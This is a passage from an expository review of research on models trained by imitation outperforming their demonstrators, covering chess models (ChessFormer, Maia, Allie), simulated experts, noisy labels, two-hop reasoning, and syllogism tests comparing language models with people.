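If one of ten experts knows the right answer and the other nine spread their guesses evenly over 20 possible answers, the right answer gets 14.5% of the vote and each wrong one gets 4.5%. One specialist is therefore enough to decide the vote. The vote can beat every individual expert only if the test covers at least two fields, because a specialist in the only field tested would already have a perfect score.

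This depends heavily on the other nine guessing at random. If each of them chose the same tempting wrong answer 20% of the time and spread their other guesses evenly, that answer would get 18% and the right one about 14%, and the copy at low temperature would be wrong every time. The third and fourth propositions thus assume independent errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a follow-up study, states explicitly that low temperature removes errors as long as they are uncorrelated. Only an experiment can show whether real chess players' blunders meet that condition.

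### Training a model on games below a rating limit

Zhang and colleagues trained several small language models of about 50 million parameters, which they call ChessFormers. They drew on about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023 and capped players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. (*Chessformer* (2026) describes an unrelated chess network trained on games that a chess program played against itself.)

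Each game is a line of standard notation, such as 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, which the model reads one character at a time. It gets no board, rules or ratings. The result of the game appears only after the last move, so the model cannot use it when choosing a move. To play, the model continues the record of the game so far. It can write an illegal move, and it loses if it fails to produce a legal one in five attempts.

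The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three weakened levels. They had first estimated the Lichess ratings of those levels, about 1550, 1840 and 2140, from games against the Maia programs described below.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most likely move, the model limited to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 and the model limited to 1300 reached about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 scores about 93% against one rated 1000. That 450-point gap is far larger than the margin of error in the Stockfish ratings, which was about 45 to 60 points. Lowering the temperature adds no outside judgment of which moves are good, so the models surpassed the players they imitated through imitation alone.

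The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1500 also played at about 1500, so it did not outplay the best players in its data, but it was still better than the typical one.

### Where the improvement comes from

A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked whether low temperature helps a little in every position or a lot in a few. They took 100 games that the model limited to 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish. For each of the model's moves, about 38 per game, they drew 100 moves from the model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. They repeated this at temperature 0.75.

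| Temperature | Chance of winning | Plays Stockfish's first choice | Plays one of Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain at the lowest temperature was 2.15 percentage points, and in some positions it was over 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the lopsided spread of the gains that the improvement comes mainly from relatively large gains in a few positions. In one of their examples, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every move except rook to e4 loses heavily. As the temperature falls, the model's choices converge on that move.

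The model remains a weak player, choosing Stockfish's preferred move less than a third of the time even at its best. Lower temperature suppresses both people's scattered blunders and the mistakes the network makes because it has learned the game imperfectly. Only the first effect supports the argument about slips, and the measurement cannot separate the two.

### Is variety among the players the reason?

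Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity in the data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player with added noise. If so, a vote among 1500-rated players would have less random error to remove.

To test this, they measured how much players' choices vary in the same position, using normalized entropy:

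$$H(x)=\frac{-\sum_y f(y\mid x)\log_2 f(y\mid x)}{\log_2|\mathcal Y|}$$

Here $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of legal moves. The measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. If there are 32 legal moves and players split evenly between two of them, it is 0.2. From a million games in each dataset, the researchers kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per dataset. Average entropy was highest in the games limited to 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500, as the explanation predicts.

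This is weak support. Almost every position between about move 16 and the endgame is unique, so the researchers could not measure entropy in the middle of the game, where many games are decided. Common positions come mostly from openings, which better players may have memorized. Harmless variety, such as a choice between two equally good first moves, also raises entropy just as independent blunders do. With only three datasets, anything else that changes steadily with rating would fit equally well.

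Zhang and colleagues also built a simulation in which five artificial experts sort random data into ten classes, each using the correct rule with random noise added. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the noise was large and the temperature low. But adding noise makes the experts less accurate as well as more varied, and their errors are independent by design. A direct test in chess would compare groups of players who have the same rating but differ in how much their choices vary, and they did not run one.

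All three models finished at about the same rating, so another possible explanation is that a network of this size, playing without a board, cannot do much better than 1500, whatever it learns from. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, provides some evidence against this. His larger chess network played 200 games against each of several public models, with both sides always choosing their most likely legal move. It outplayed the ChessFormer limited to 1500 by 363 rating points and Chess-GPT by only 166, and the margins of error do not overlap. Chess-GPT is the same size as ChessFormer and also reads games one character at a time. Size alone is therefore unlikely to have held ChessFormer back, although the two models may differ in training as well as in the games they learned from.

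### Maia, a committee of average players

Zhang and Malach (2024), who co-wrote the study, say in a post also called *Transcendence* that an older program, Maia, gave them the idea. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine versions of Maia, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Maia plays the move it predicts a person is most likely to make, without searching ahead. It was built to predict human moves rather than to win, and its best versions matched the human move about 53% of the time, compared with at most 46% for ordinary chess programs.

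The programs seemed stronger than the players they copied. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, compare playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Records of the 1100 version's Lichess account show ratings of 1582 in slow games, 1510 in rapid games and 1459 in blitz, the fastest of the three. All three ratings are well above those of the best players in its training band.

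Anderson and colleagues say that every version plays above the level it was trained on. But the 1900 version had a Lichess rating of only 1751 in rapid games. Account ratings are a rough measure, because opponents choose whether to play a bot. According to CSSLab's *maia-chess*, the project's code page, the programs always play the same move in a given position, so the Lichess accounts use prepared openings for variety. Those openings could raise or lower a rating, and an opponent who finds a winning line may be able to repeat it.

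A chess program trained on weak players' games repeats the mistakes that those players share. Anderson and colleagues describe a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move, b6, which the Maia programs predict people will keep playing until they reach a rating of about 1500. Each Maia plays the move it predicts, so those that predict b6 make the same mistake. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time, and in those positions it would make the same blunder.

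Other results suggest that human chess errors are partly shared and partly independent. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether more than 10% of the people who faced a common position had blundered. It was right 76.9% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%, so people tend to go wrong in the same positions, though not necessarily with the same move. *Maia-2* (2024), on a later version of the program, reports that bad moves are more random and harder to predict than good ones, and a vote can remove that kind of randomness.

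The nine Maias can also be used to test the diversity explanation. Suppose weaker players are noisy versions of 1500-rated players, but 1500-rated players are not just noisy versions of stronger ones. Then the most likely move should change less between 1100 and 1500 than between 1500 and 1900. The 1500 version chooses the same move as the 1100 version in 74% of positions, and as the 1900 version also in 74%. This is only mild evidence against the explanation, since a few decisive positions could differ without affecting the percentages much.

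### Copies of strong players

Perhaps good play is harder to imitate. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a larger network, Allie, on 91 million blitz games. Allie receives both players' ratings along with the moves, so its users can set the level it imitates. The researchers put several versions of Allie on Lichess, along with the Maia model closest to each opponent's rating, and collected 7,483 games against 2,412 people. They then calculated a performance rating, roughly the rating of a player who would be expected to get the same results.

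| Program | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest Maia | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie at temperature 1, set to the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie's most likely move, set to a rating of 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie at the opponent's rating, with search | 1196 | 2528 |

Against weak players, Allie at temperature 1 played at almost exactly their level, as the first proposition predicts for a good copy. Maia was stronger than these opponents, but by much less than its account ratings suggest. Against strong players, the 1900 Maia performed at 2138, nearly 400 points above its rapid rating on Lichess. Given these figures, it is unclear whether the 1900 Maia was better or worse than the people it copied. The ChessFormers' exact ratings are also somewhat less certain, because they are based on games against Maia, but this doubt is hardly enough to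 erase a lead of 450 points.

The last column shows the effect of temperature alone, because both versions of Allie without search were imitating 2500-rated players. Playing the most likely move raised Allie's performance from 2136 to 2260, still 240 points below the players it imitated. A perfect copy would have matched them at temperature 1, so Allie had failed to learn part of what they do, and a vote cannot restore a skill missing from the learned probabilities.

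Allie matched the strong players when search was added. This version looks ahead from the current position, and looks further where it expects a person to think for longer. Yudkowsky's point that people can think at length while a model has a fixed number of steps seems to apply here. But Allie judges the positions it reaches with an estimate of who will win, which it learned from the results of human games. Those results are a signal of success, so this version did more than copy moves to match the strong players.

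If strong play depends more on looking ahead, a copy that cannot look ahead will improve less on its demonstrators as their ratings rise, even if their errors remain just as varied. That would also explain the failure at 1500. Badanin found a similar limit when he trained copies of 14 individual players, ten of them among the world's current best. The copies stayed within 40 points of the general network they started from, which was rated 1890 on Stockfish's own scale. The copy of Hikaru Nakamura moved furthest towards its player's habits and lost the most strength, falling to 1850.

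### Positions that nobody has played

Most chess positions after the opening have never occurred before, so every full game tests a model on new positions. ChessFormer therefore could not have reached 1500 by storing moves. Zhang and colleagues also found that positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together in the network's internal representations, which suggests that it groups positions by something more useful than their exact sequence of moves.

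Zhang and colleagues say, however, that their evidence shows "just denoising of errors", not "novel abstract reasoning". Their proofs assume that the test resembles the training data, and they say they would have to drop this assumption to cover reasoning or new combinations of skills.

Random positions test how far the learned skill extends beyond games that people would play. In games made of random legal moves, Allie's first choice was legal 99.9% of the time, but this fell to 96.6% when its king was in check and few moves were allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which an opponent tries to steer a model into making illegal moves. Models trained to continue Lichess games resisted surprisingly well when play began from ordinary openings. The attack succeeded more often when play began after 10, 20 or 30 random moves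 by each side, and its success rate rose as positions became less familiar. The proposed explanation is that these models learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones, which kept them in familiar positions where gaps in their knowledge of the rules rarely showed.

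## Networks trained on simulated experts with known errors

The chess study could not establish whether players' blunders were independent, because nobody knows what each player would have done in every position. Experimenters who simulate the experts avoid this problem because they know the right answer to every question and every wrong answer each expert gives. They can also choose whether the experts make the same errors or different ones.

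*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, by Natalie Abreu and three researchers who worked on the chess study, uses such a world. It is a knowledge graph, a web of about 25,000 names joined by 54,500 facts. The researchers took its structure from a database of real facts and had a language model replace the real names with invented ones. For example, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, where Morrathis Voidstrider is the head of government. Because the names are invented, a model could learn these facts only from the simulated experts.

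Each expert has its own copy of the graph. The researchers make some of the facts in each copy false by swapping a name for another of the same kind, such as one country for another. The expert then writes paragraphs made of sentences like "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." The researchers train a language model on all the experts' paragraphs, then ask it to complete such sentences and compare its answers with the true graph.

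### Outvoting false beliefs

Abreu and her colleagues describe three ways for a model to beat every expert it imitates. One is skill denoising, in which all the experts write about everything but make different errors, which a vote can remove. The researchers gave every expert the same share of true facts and drew each expert's false facts separately. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the sentences correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own, as the proofs in the chess study predict.

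The accuracy of a vote depends heavily on the number of experts. Suppose each expert is right 20% of the time and no two wrong answers are the same. A vote between two experts, with ties broken at random, is still right only 20% of the time. A vote among five is right about 34% of the time. A vote among 100 is almost always right, because about 20 experts give the correct answer and each wrong answer gets only one vote.

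Each expert in this experiment has fixed false beliefs and repeats them whenever the subject comes up. The model avoids these errors only because the other experts do not share them. A vote can therefore correct fixed false beliefs as well as careless mistakes, provided that the mistakes differ from person to person. But the task is to recall facts, so it does not test how well an expert carries out a method.

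### Corrupted labels

Image classifiers had already shown the same effect at much higher levels of error. Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on correctly labelled images mixed with randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels per correct one, a network still classified over 90% of new handwritten digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the right class was among a network's top five predictions 70% of the time with five random labels per correct one.

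Even with 100 random labels for each correct one, the right digit is still slightly more common than any wrong digit. It gets about 11 of every 101 labels, ten of them by chance, while each wrong digit gets about 10. As the network adjusts its connections after each batch of images, the adjustments caused by random labels roughly cancel out, while those caused by correct labels add up. Because the remaining signal is weak, the network needs more data. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

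The researchers reused each image many times with different labels, which might have let the network average those labels. When they put the random labels on new images instead, the results hardly changed.

They also tested errors that favour particular wrong answers. With 20 noisy labels for every correct one, they made one wrong digit increasingly common among the labels. Accuracy stayed about the same until that digit was nearly as common as the right one. It made little difference whether people or networks would easily confuse the two digits.

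Later work made these limits more exact. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) gives a mathematical guarantee for errors spread evenly across the wrong classes, and leaves other patterns to future work. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) calculates the share of wrong labels at which an ideal classifier can fail. With ten classes, that share is 90% if the errors are spread evenly, the same limit as for the handwritten digits, but 50% if all the errors in a class go to one other class.

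Both thresholds assume that every example in a class is equally likely to be mislabeled. When Oyen and colleagues concentrated the errors on certain kinds of examples in simulated data, a network lost considerable accuracy with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. Even when few labels are wrong overall, most of the labels within a group of similar examples can be wrong, and the network then learns the wrong answer for the whole group.

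### Errors that people actually make

People's errors are concentrated in this way. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to label the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, with three workers for each photograph. They also made artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between classes. If workers labelled a quarter of the trucks as cars, for example, the researchers labelled a random quarter of the trucks as cars. They then trained the same kind of network on each set of labels and tested it on photographs with known classes.

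| Labels used for training | Labels wrong | Network wrong after human errors | Network wrong after artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker's label | about 18% | 14–15% | 9% |
| Majority vote of three workers | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| A wrong label if any worker gave one | 40% | 22% | 13% |

A network trained on correct labels was wrong 7% of the time. A network trained on one worker's labels made slightly fewer errors than the workers, but the improvement was much smaller than with artificial errors. The network trained on the workers' majority vote was wrong more often than the vote. The networks were tested on different photographs from the ones the workers labelled, so small differences mean little. Workers tended to mislabel ambiguous or misleading photographs, and the networks memorized those wrong labels more readily than artificial ones. In a companion set with 100 classes, the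 most common label for streetcars, shrews and pine trees was wrong.

Better training methods recovered most of the lost accuracy. One of them, DivideMix, uses two networks to estimate which labels are wrong and relies less on those labels. Trained on single workers' labels, it was wrong 5% of the time, less often than the majority vote of three workers. Its training included no information about which labels were right, so this is still imitation. The result supports the argument about slips better than a vote does, because DivideMix found bad labels by checking them against patterns in the rest of the data.

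In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested multi-step written mathematics instead of single-answer labels. He trained small language models on 5,000 problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another they all followed a consistent false rule. When it always wrote its most likely continuation, the largest of the main models (86 million parameters) solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule.

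Krestnikov also measured how much probability the models gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong ones that his error generator could produce. A model that copied the training frequencies would score 50%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 59% with random errors and 49% with the false rule. Voting does not explain the small preference for correct solutions with random errors, which appeared on these problems only at the largest of the four sizes. The result comes from a single-author preprint, and Krestnikov has withdrawn his original explanation for it. In one variant there was also some preference for correct solutions over a consistent false rule, and he does not know why.

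### Learning more from whoever knows more

Where voting fails, a model may still benefit from what Cunningham called specialization, the tendency of people to write about what they know. Abreu and her colleagues call this skill selection. They prove that a model can beat two experts, $a$ and $b$, in this way only if

$$E\big[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\big]>0$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the experts' expected scores on a question, $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the probabilities that a training example of that question came from each expert, and $E$ is the average over the test questions. This means the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who answers it.

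Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about both subjects, a model that perfectly imitates their combined answers also scores 60% at temperature 1. But if the lawyer writes 80% of the legal answers and the cryptographer 80% of the cryptography answers, the model is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time on each subject. It outscores both experts on the whole test even at temperature 1, because each subject's specialist wrote most of the training answers on it.

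The condition is necessary but not sufficient for the copy to beat both experts. The copy's lead over expert $a$ is $E[g_b(r_b-r_a)]$, and its lead over expert $b$ is $E[g_a(r_a-r_b)]$. Both must be positive, but the theorem only requires their sum to be positive. If the lawyer were perfect at everything and wrote most of the answers, the sum would be positive, but the copy could not beat the lawyer.

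To test selection, the researchers divided the invented facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert more knowledge of some areas than of others. An expert who knows a share $s$ of an area mentions each fact in it with probability $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$. When $\alpha$ is 1, experts write about each area in proportion to how much of it they know, and when it is 0, they write about all areas equally. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, and $\alpha$ ranged from 0.8 to 1. Accuracy rose with $\alpha$, and with enough experts it came close to 100%.

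If experts share a misconception, though, selection can fail even when they mostly keep to their subjects. In a hypothetical area, one specialist knows 90% of the facts and nine other people know 5% each. When $\alpha$ is 1, about 62% of the statements about the area are true. When it is 0.8, only 30% are true, because the nine together write more about it than the specialist, even though each writes only a little. If those nine all believe the same falsehood, a model that gives the most common answer will repeat it.

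The experiment does not quite test this case. The false facts came from random swaps, and the method as described does not make experts share them. The reported accuracies also come from models giving their most likely answers. Some of the success may therefore be ordinary denoising, and the support for the claim that selection works at temperature 1 comes from the mathematics rather than these results.

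### Questions that no single expert could answer

In skill generalization, as in Cunningham's interpolation, no expert knows the answer, but several together know the facts it depends on. For example, one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. The model has to identify who governs the place where Glimmerhold died.

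For this test, the researchers gave each expert a single area and removed all false facts. They trained a larger, billion-parameter model on paragraphs of single facts and on up to 80,000 two-step facts that fell within one expert's area. The model recalled single facts almost perfectly but correctly completed only 34% of two-step facts that crossed areas. Guessing the most common name of the right type would have scored about 20%. Rewriting the single facts in more varied language raised the score to 37%, while rewording the two-step facts did not help.

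Abreu and her colleagues argue that a network will learn to combine facts when this is simpler than memorizing the combinations. Memorizing requires storing every two-step fact in the training data, while combining requires storing the one-step facts and a procedure of fixed size. Here there were 80,000 two-step facts and 54,500 one-step facts, so combining should have been simpler unless the procedure was very large. Yet accuracy rose only gradually as the researchers added examples, so a preference for simplicity does not seem to be enough to explain this.

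Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on small networks that they trained from scratch. These networks learned to combine two facts if the second fact had already been the second step of a training question, but failed if it had appeared in training only on its own. A network processes a question through a fixed sequence of layers. When a fact appears on its own, the early layers find the answer and the later layers pass it on, so the later layers never learn to look that fact up. Running the same layers twice largely solved the problem. This may also be why more two-step examples helped in the invented world, since they used more facts as the second step.

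Larger models have failed in the same way. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models recalled the single facts but did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of someone's spouse without writing out intermediate steps. However, they could combine two facts that appeared in the same training document, or an invented fact with one they knew from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn that such failures may partly reflect an artificial way of teaching facts.

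Writing down the intermediate step helped in both studies. In the invented world, accuracy rose to over 60% when the model named Galadron Abyss before giving its answer. It then had to recall who governs Galadron Abyss, which one of the experts had stated in the training data. Each step now needs a fact that some expert has stated, so the problem changes from skill generalization to skill selection.

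The model still does more than pool the experts' knowledge. The experts showed, on their own subjects, how to find one name and use it to look up another, and the model applied this procedure to pairs of facts that nobody had combined. This is some evidence that a method can carry over to new material, although every question had the same two-step form. It doesn't show that the model makes fewer reasoning errors than its demonstrators, because these experts never made any. The model overcame gaps in what each expert knew, but it still missed many questions for which it could recall both facts.

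## Syllogisms: language models compared with people

Syllogisms, which are short logic puzzles, are a better test of copied reasoning than chess or the simulated experts. Nobody can list all the ways chess players blunder, and the simulated experts made no reasoning errors. Psychologists have studied syllogisms since the early twentieth century and know which ones people get wrong and which wrong answers they give. Researchers can give the same puzzles to a language model trained on human writing and see which of these errors it makes.

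A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and concerns three groups, such as artists, bakers and chemists. Each premise relates two of the groups with "all", "some", "no" or "some are not". The conclusion relates the two groups that don't appear together in either premise. The conclusion is valid if it must be true whenever the premises are true.

If all bakers are artists and some bakers are chemists, then some artists are chemists, because the bakers who are chemists are also artists. No conclusion about how artists relate to chemists follows from "some artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists", because the bakers who are artists and the bakers who are chemists may be different people. It is still tempting to conclude that some artists are chemists.

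Each premise can take four forms, and the groups can appear in four orders, which gives 64 possible pairs of premises. Only 27 of them imply a conclusion.

### Three common errors

Belief bias is the tendency to accept or reject an argument according to whether its conclusion is believable. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds reasonable but is invalid, since the same form of argument would prove that mice are insects because both need oxygen. "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk" sounds wrong but is valid, since the conclusion follows from the premises even though the first premise is false. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1983 experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time. Psychologists use the broader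 term "content effect" for any influence of a problem's subject matter on how well people reason about it.

A conversion error reverses a premise, for example by reading "all A are B" as "all B are A". *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a school where every student who scores above 90 gets an A. It doesn't follow that every student with an A scored above 90. Given "all bakers are artists" and "all bakers are chemists", someone who reverses the first premise will conclude that all artists are chemists.

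The atmosphere effect is the tendency to choose a conclusion that sounds like the premises. After "some canines are pets" and "some pets are smart", the conclusion "some canines are smart" seems natural because it also begins with "some". It happens to be true, but the premises don't imply it.

### PaLM 2 against 139 people

*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared people with PaLM 2, a family of Google language models in four sizes. The models had been pretrained but not trained further on human preferences, so the study tests imitation alone.

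The human answers came from an earlier online experiment in which 139 people, after a short practice, answered each of the 64 syllogisms once, choosing from eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". Eisape and colleagues gave the models the same nine options. They wrote 30 versions of each syllogism, each about a different set of people, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, with no obvious connection between them, so that beliefs about them could not help. They prompted the models to think step by step. For each of the 1,920 problems, they drew 30 short answers at a temperature of 0.5 and counted the most common conclusion as the model's answer.

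On the 27 syllogisms that imply a conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The two largest models beat the human average, although the largest did slightly worse than the second largest.

This comparison favors the models because the model's score comes from a majority vote over 30 attempts, while the human score is the average of individuals. Eisape and colleagues note that people's wrong answers to a syllogism usually vary. A majority vote among the 139 people would therefore have been a fairer comparison, and it would probably also have scored above 50%.

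The figures also leave out the 37 syllogisms from which nothing follows. The models almost never answered "nothing follows", so their accuracy on these syllogisms was close to 0%. People are also reluctant to give that answer, but much less so. A model that got 75% of the other 27 right and none of the 37 would score 32% overall. The low accuracy was partly due to how the researchers asked the question. When they showed the models one conclusion at a time and asked whether it was valid, the models rejected all eight conclusions for a substantial share of the 37 but became less accurate on the other 27.

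### Which errors PaLM 2 kept

The syllogisms that were difficult for PaLM 2 were also difficult for people, but the larger models solved some that most people get wrong. For example, "some bakers are artists" and "no bakers are chemists" together imply that some artists are not chemists. People did barely better than chance on syllogisms of this form, and the two largest models did much better.

All four models, regardless of size, shared a human preference about which term a conclusion should begin with. When the premises go from artists to bakers and then from bakers to chemists, people prefer conclusions that begin with artists. When the premises go from bakers to artists and then from chemists to bakers, people prefer conclusions that begin with chemists, although the order makes no logical difference. The preference was somewhat stronger in the models than in people.

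The models also kept errors that people make with confidence. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% give the right answer, which is that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists. Answers usually vary widely when accuracy is low, so Eisape and colleagues looked for fallacies in syllogisms where accuracy was low but nearly all the answers agreed. The three clearest human fallacies also stood out in PaLM 2's answers, and the larger models matched the human pattern more closely than the smaller ones. For the syllogism about artists and bakers, accuracy was very low at every model size.

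A larger model, answering by vote, avoided many errors on which people disagree but still made several on which they agree, as we would expect from the invented questions A and B in the first section.

It is less clear that the improvement came from leaving out people's mistakes. The 139 participants did not write PaLM 2's training text, which also included source code and mathematics. Eisape and colleagues suggest that the code may have taught the models to reason better. If so, the models did better partly by imitating people who reasoned more carefully than the participants. Llama 2, a family of Meta models, was only about as accurate as people overall. It failed on some syllogisms that people find easy but showed the same sensitivity to order.

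Eisape and colleagues also compared the models with mReasoner, a program that simulates human reasoning. It represents a few individuals who fit the premises, draws a conclusion from them, and sometimes searches for a counterexample before answering. The larger PaLM 2 models answered more like versions of the program that often search for counterexamples. This held even when the researchers compared only wrong answers, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain it. The result is some evidence that larger models learned a more careful version of a human method, but the resemblance is only in the answers. Llama 2 also did not show this pattern once the researchers controlled for accuracy.

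### When the conclusion is believable

Unlike Eisape and colleagues, Lampinen and colleagues included beliefs in their puzzles. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen them in training. In 2023 they gave 625 people in the United Kingdom one question from each of three tasks, and later offered a second group of 360 people a bonus for solving the hardest task. They put the same questions to five models, including Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The models had to choose an answer without writing out any steps.

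In the easiest task, people and models had to say what follows from a premise such as "puddles are bigger than seas". They nearly always gave the correct answer, in this case that seas are smaller than puddles, and belief had no clear effect on accuracy. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed, and they tended to accept an argument with a believable conclusion whether or not it was valid. Models also tended to fail on the same syllogisms as people, and they were less confident on those that people took longer to answer.

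The hardest task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct cards are D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

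The models were generally more accurate than people on this task, and realistic rules helped them even more than they helped people. People often made the error of choosing the two cards that the rule mentions. Models did this less often, but they more often chose a card like the F, which cannot break the rule. This difference in errors partly depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

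Haste probably explains some of the human errors on this task. People who took longer were more accurate, and the slowest 15%, who spent over 80 seconds, did better than chance when the rule was realistic. But they did no better than chance on arbitrary rules, and Lampinen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even academic mathematicians solved problems with such rules less than half the time. A model that imitated people without their haste would therefore avoid only some of their errors.

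Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for belief bias in models. The models may have copied people's bad inferences about unbelievable statements. Or they may have developed the bias themselves, because most of what people write is believable and favoring believable statements helps a model predict text. In the second case, a model could acquire the bias even from text with no fallacies, if that text were mostly about the real world. Telling these explanations apart would require training models on different texts, which Lampinen and colleagues propose but did not do.

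### GPT-4 and reversed premises

Ozeki and colleagues tested all three biases with NeuBAROCO, a set of syllogisms in English and Japanese. They based it on a test that 440 people had taken in Japanese. The set includes 80 multiple-choice problems, of which some use abstract letters, some fit common beliefs and some conflict with them.

| Problems | People | GPT-4 in Japanese | GPT-4 in English | GPT-3.5 in English |
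|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 53% | 95% | 84% | 54% |
| Abstract letters | 49% | 85% | 75% | 45% |
| Fits common beliefs | 51% | 98% | 90% | 73% |
| Conflicts with common beliefs | 60% | 100% | 80% | 25% |

GPT-4 made far fewer errors than the average person. GPT-3.5 was about as accurate as people overall but, unlike people, did much worse when the problem conflicted with common beliefs. A similar total score therefore doesn't show that a model makes the same errors as people. The percentages for each problem type are rough because, judging from the figures, there were only 20 problems with abstract letters and 20 with unbelievable content.

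All these problems had a valid conclusion among their options, so the test again omitted cases where nothing follows. Ozeki and colleagues included such cases in a larger set of 790 problems, in which a model had to decide whether the premises implied a conclusion, contradicted it or did neither. GPT-4 was right on 72% of the English problems. It scored 41% on problems designed to provoke conversion errors and 51% on those designed to provoke the atmosphere effect.

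However, the correct answer to all the problems in these two groups was "neither", and GPT-4 scored only 50% on "neither" problems in general. The echo of the premises therefore had no visible effect of its own, but reversible premises seem to have caused extra errors. After three worked examples, GPT-4's score on the conversion problems rose to 50% in English and from 44% to 74% in Japanese.

To find where the errors arose, the researchers had GPT-4 translate 90 problems into logical notation before solving them. It translated 87 of the English ones correctly but solved only 83%, so most of its mistakes came from reasoning rather than from misreading the sentences. When it translated into the language of sets instead, one typical mistake was a conversion error, in which it turned "all animals are tomatoes" into the claim that animals and tomatoes are the same set.

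### Writing out the steps

By 2025, models lost much of their belief bias when they wrote out their reasoning. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models, including Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B from the Chinese company Alibaba, on syllogisms whose conclusions were either true or false in the real world. It compared the models' direct answers with those they gave after writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought.

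| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, with steps | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 68% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

The content effect in the last row is the average of two differences in accuracy. The first is accuracy on valid arguments with true conclusions minus accuracy on valid arguments with false conclusions. The second is accuracy on invalid arguments with false conclusions minus accuracy on invalid arguments with true conclusions. The content effect is 0 if believability makes no difference and 1 if it determines every answer.

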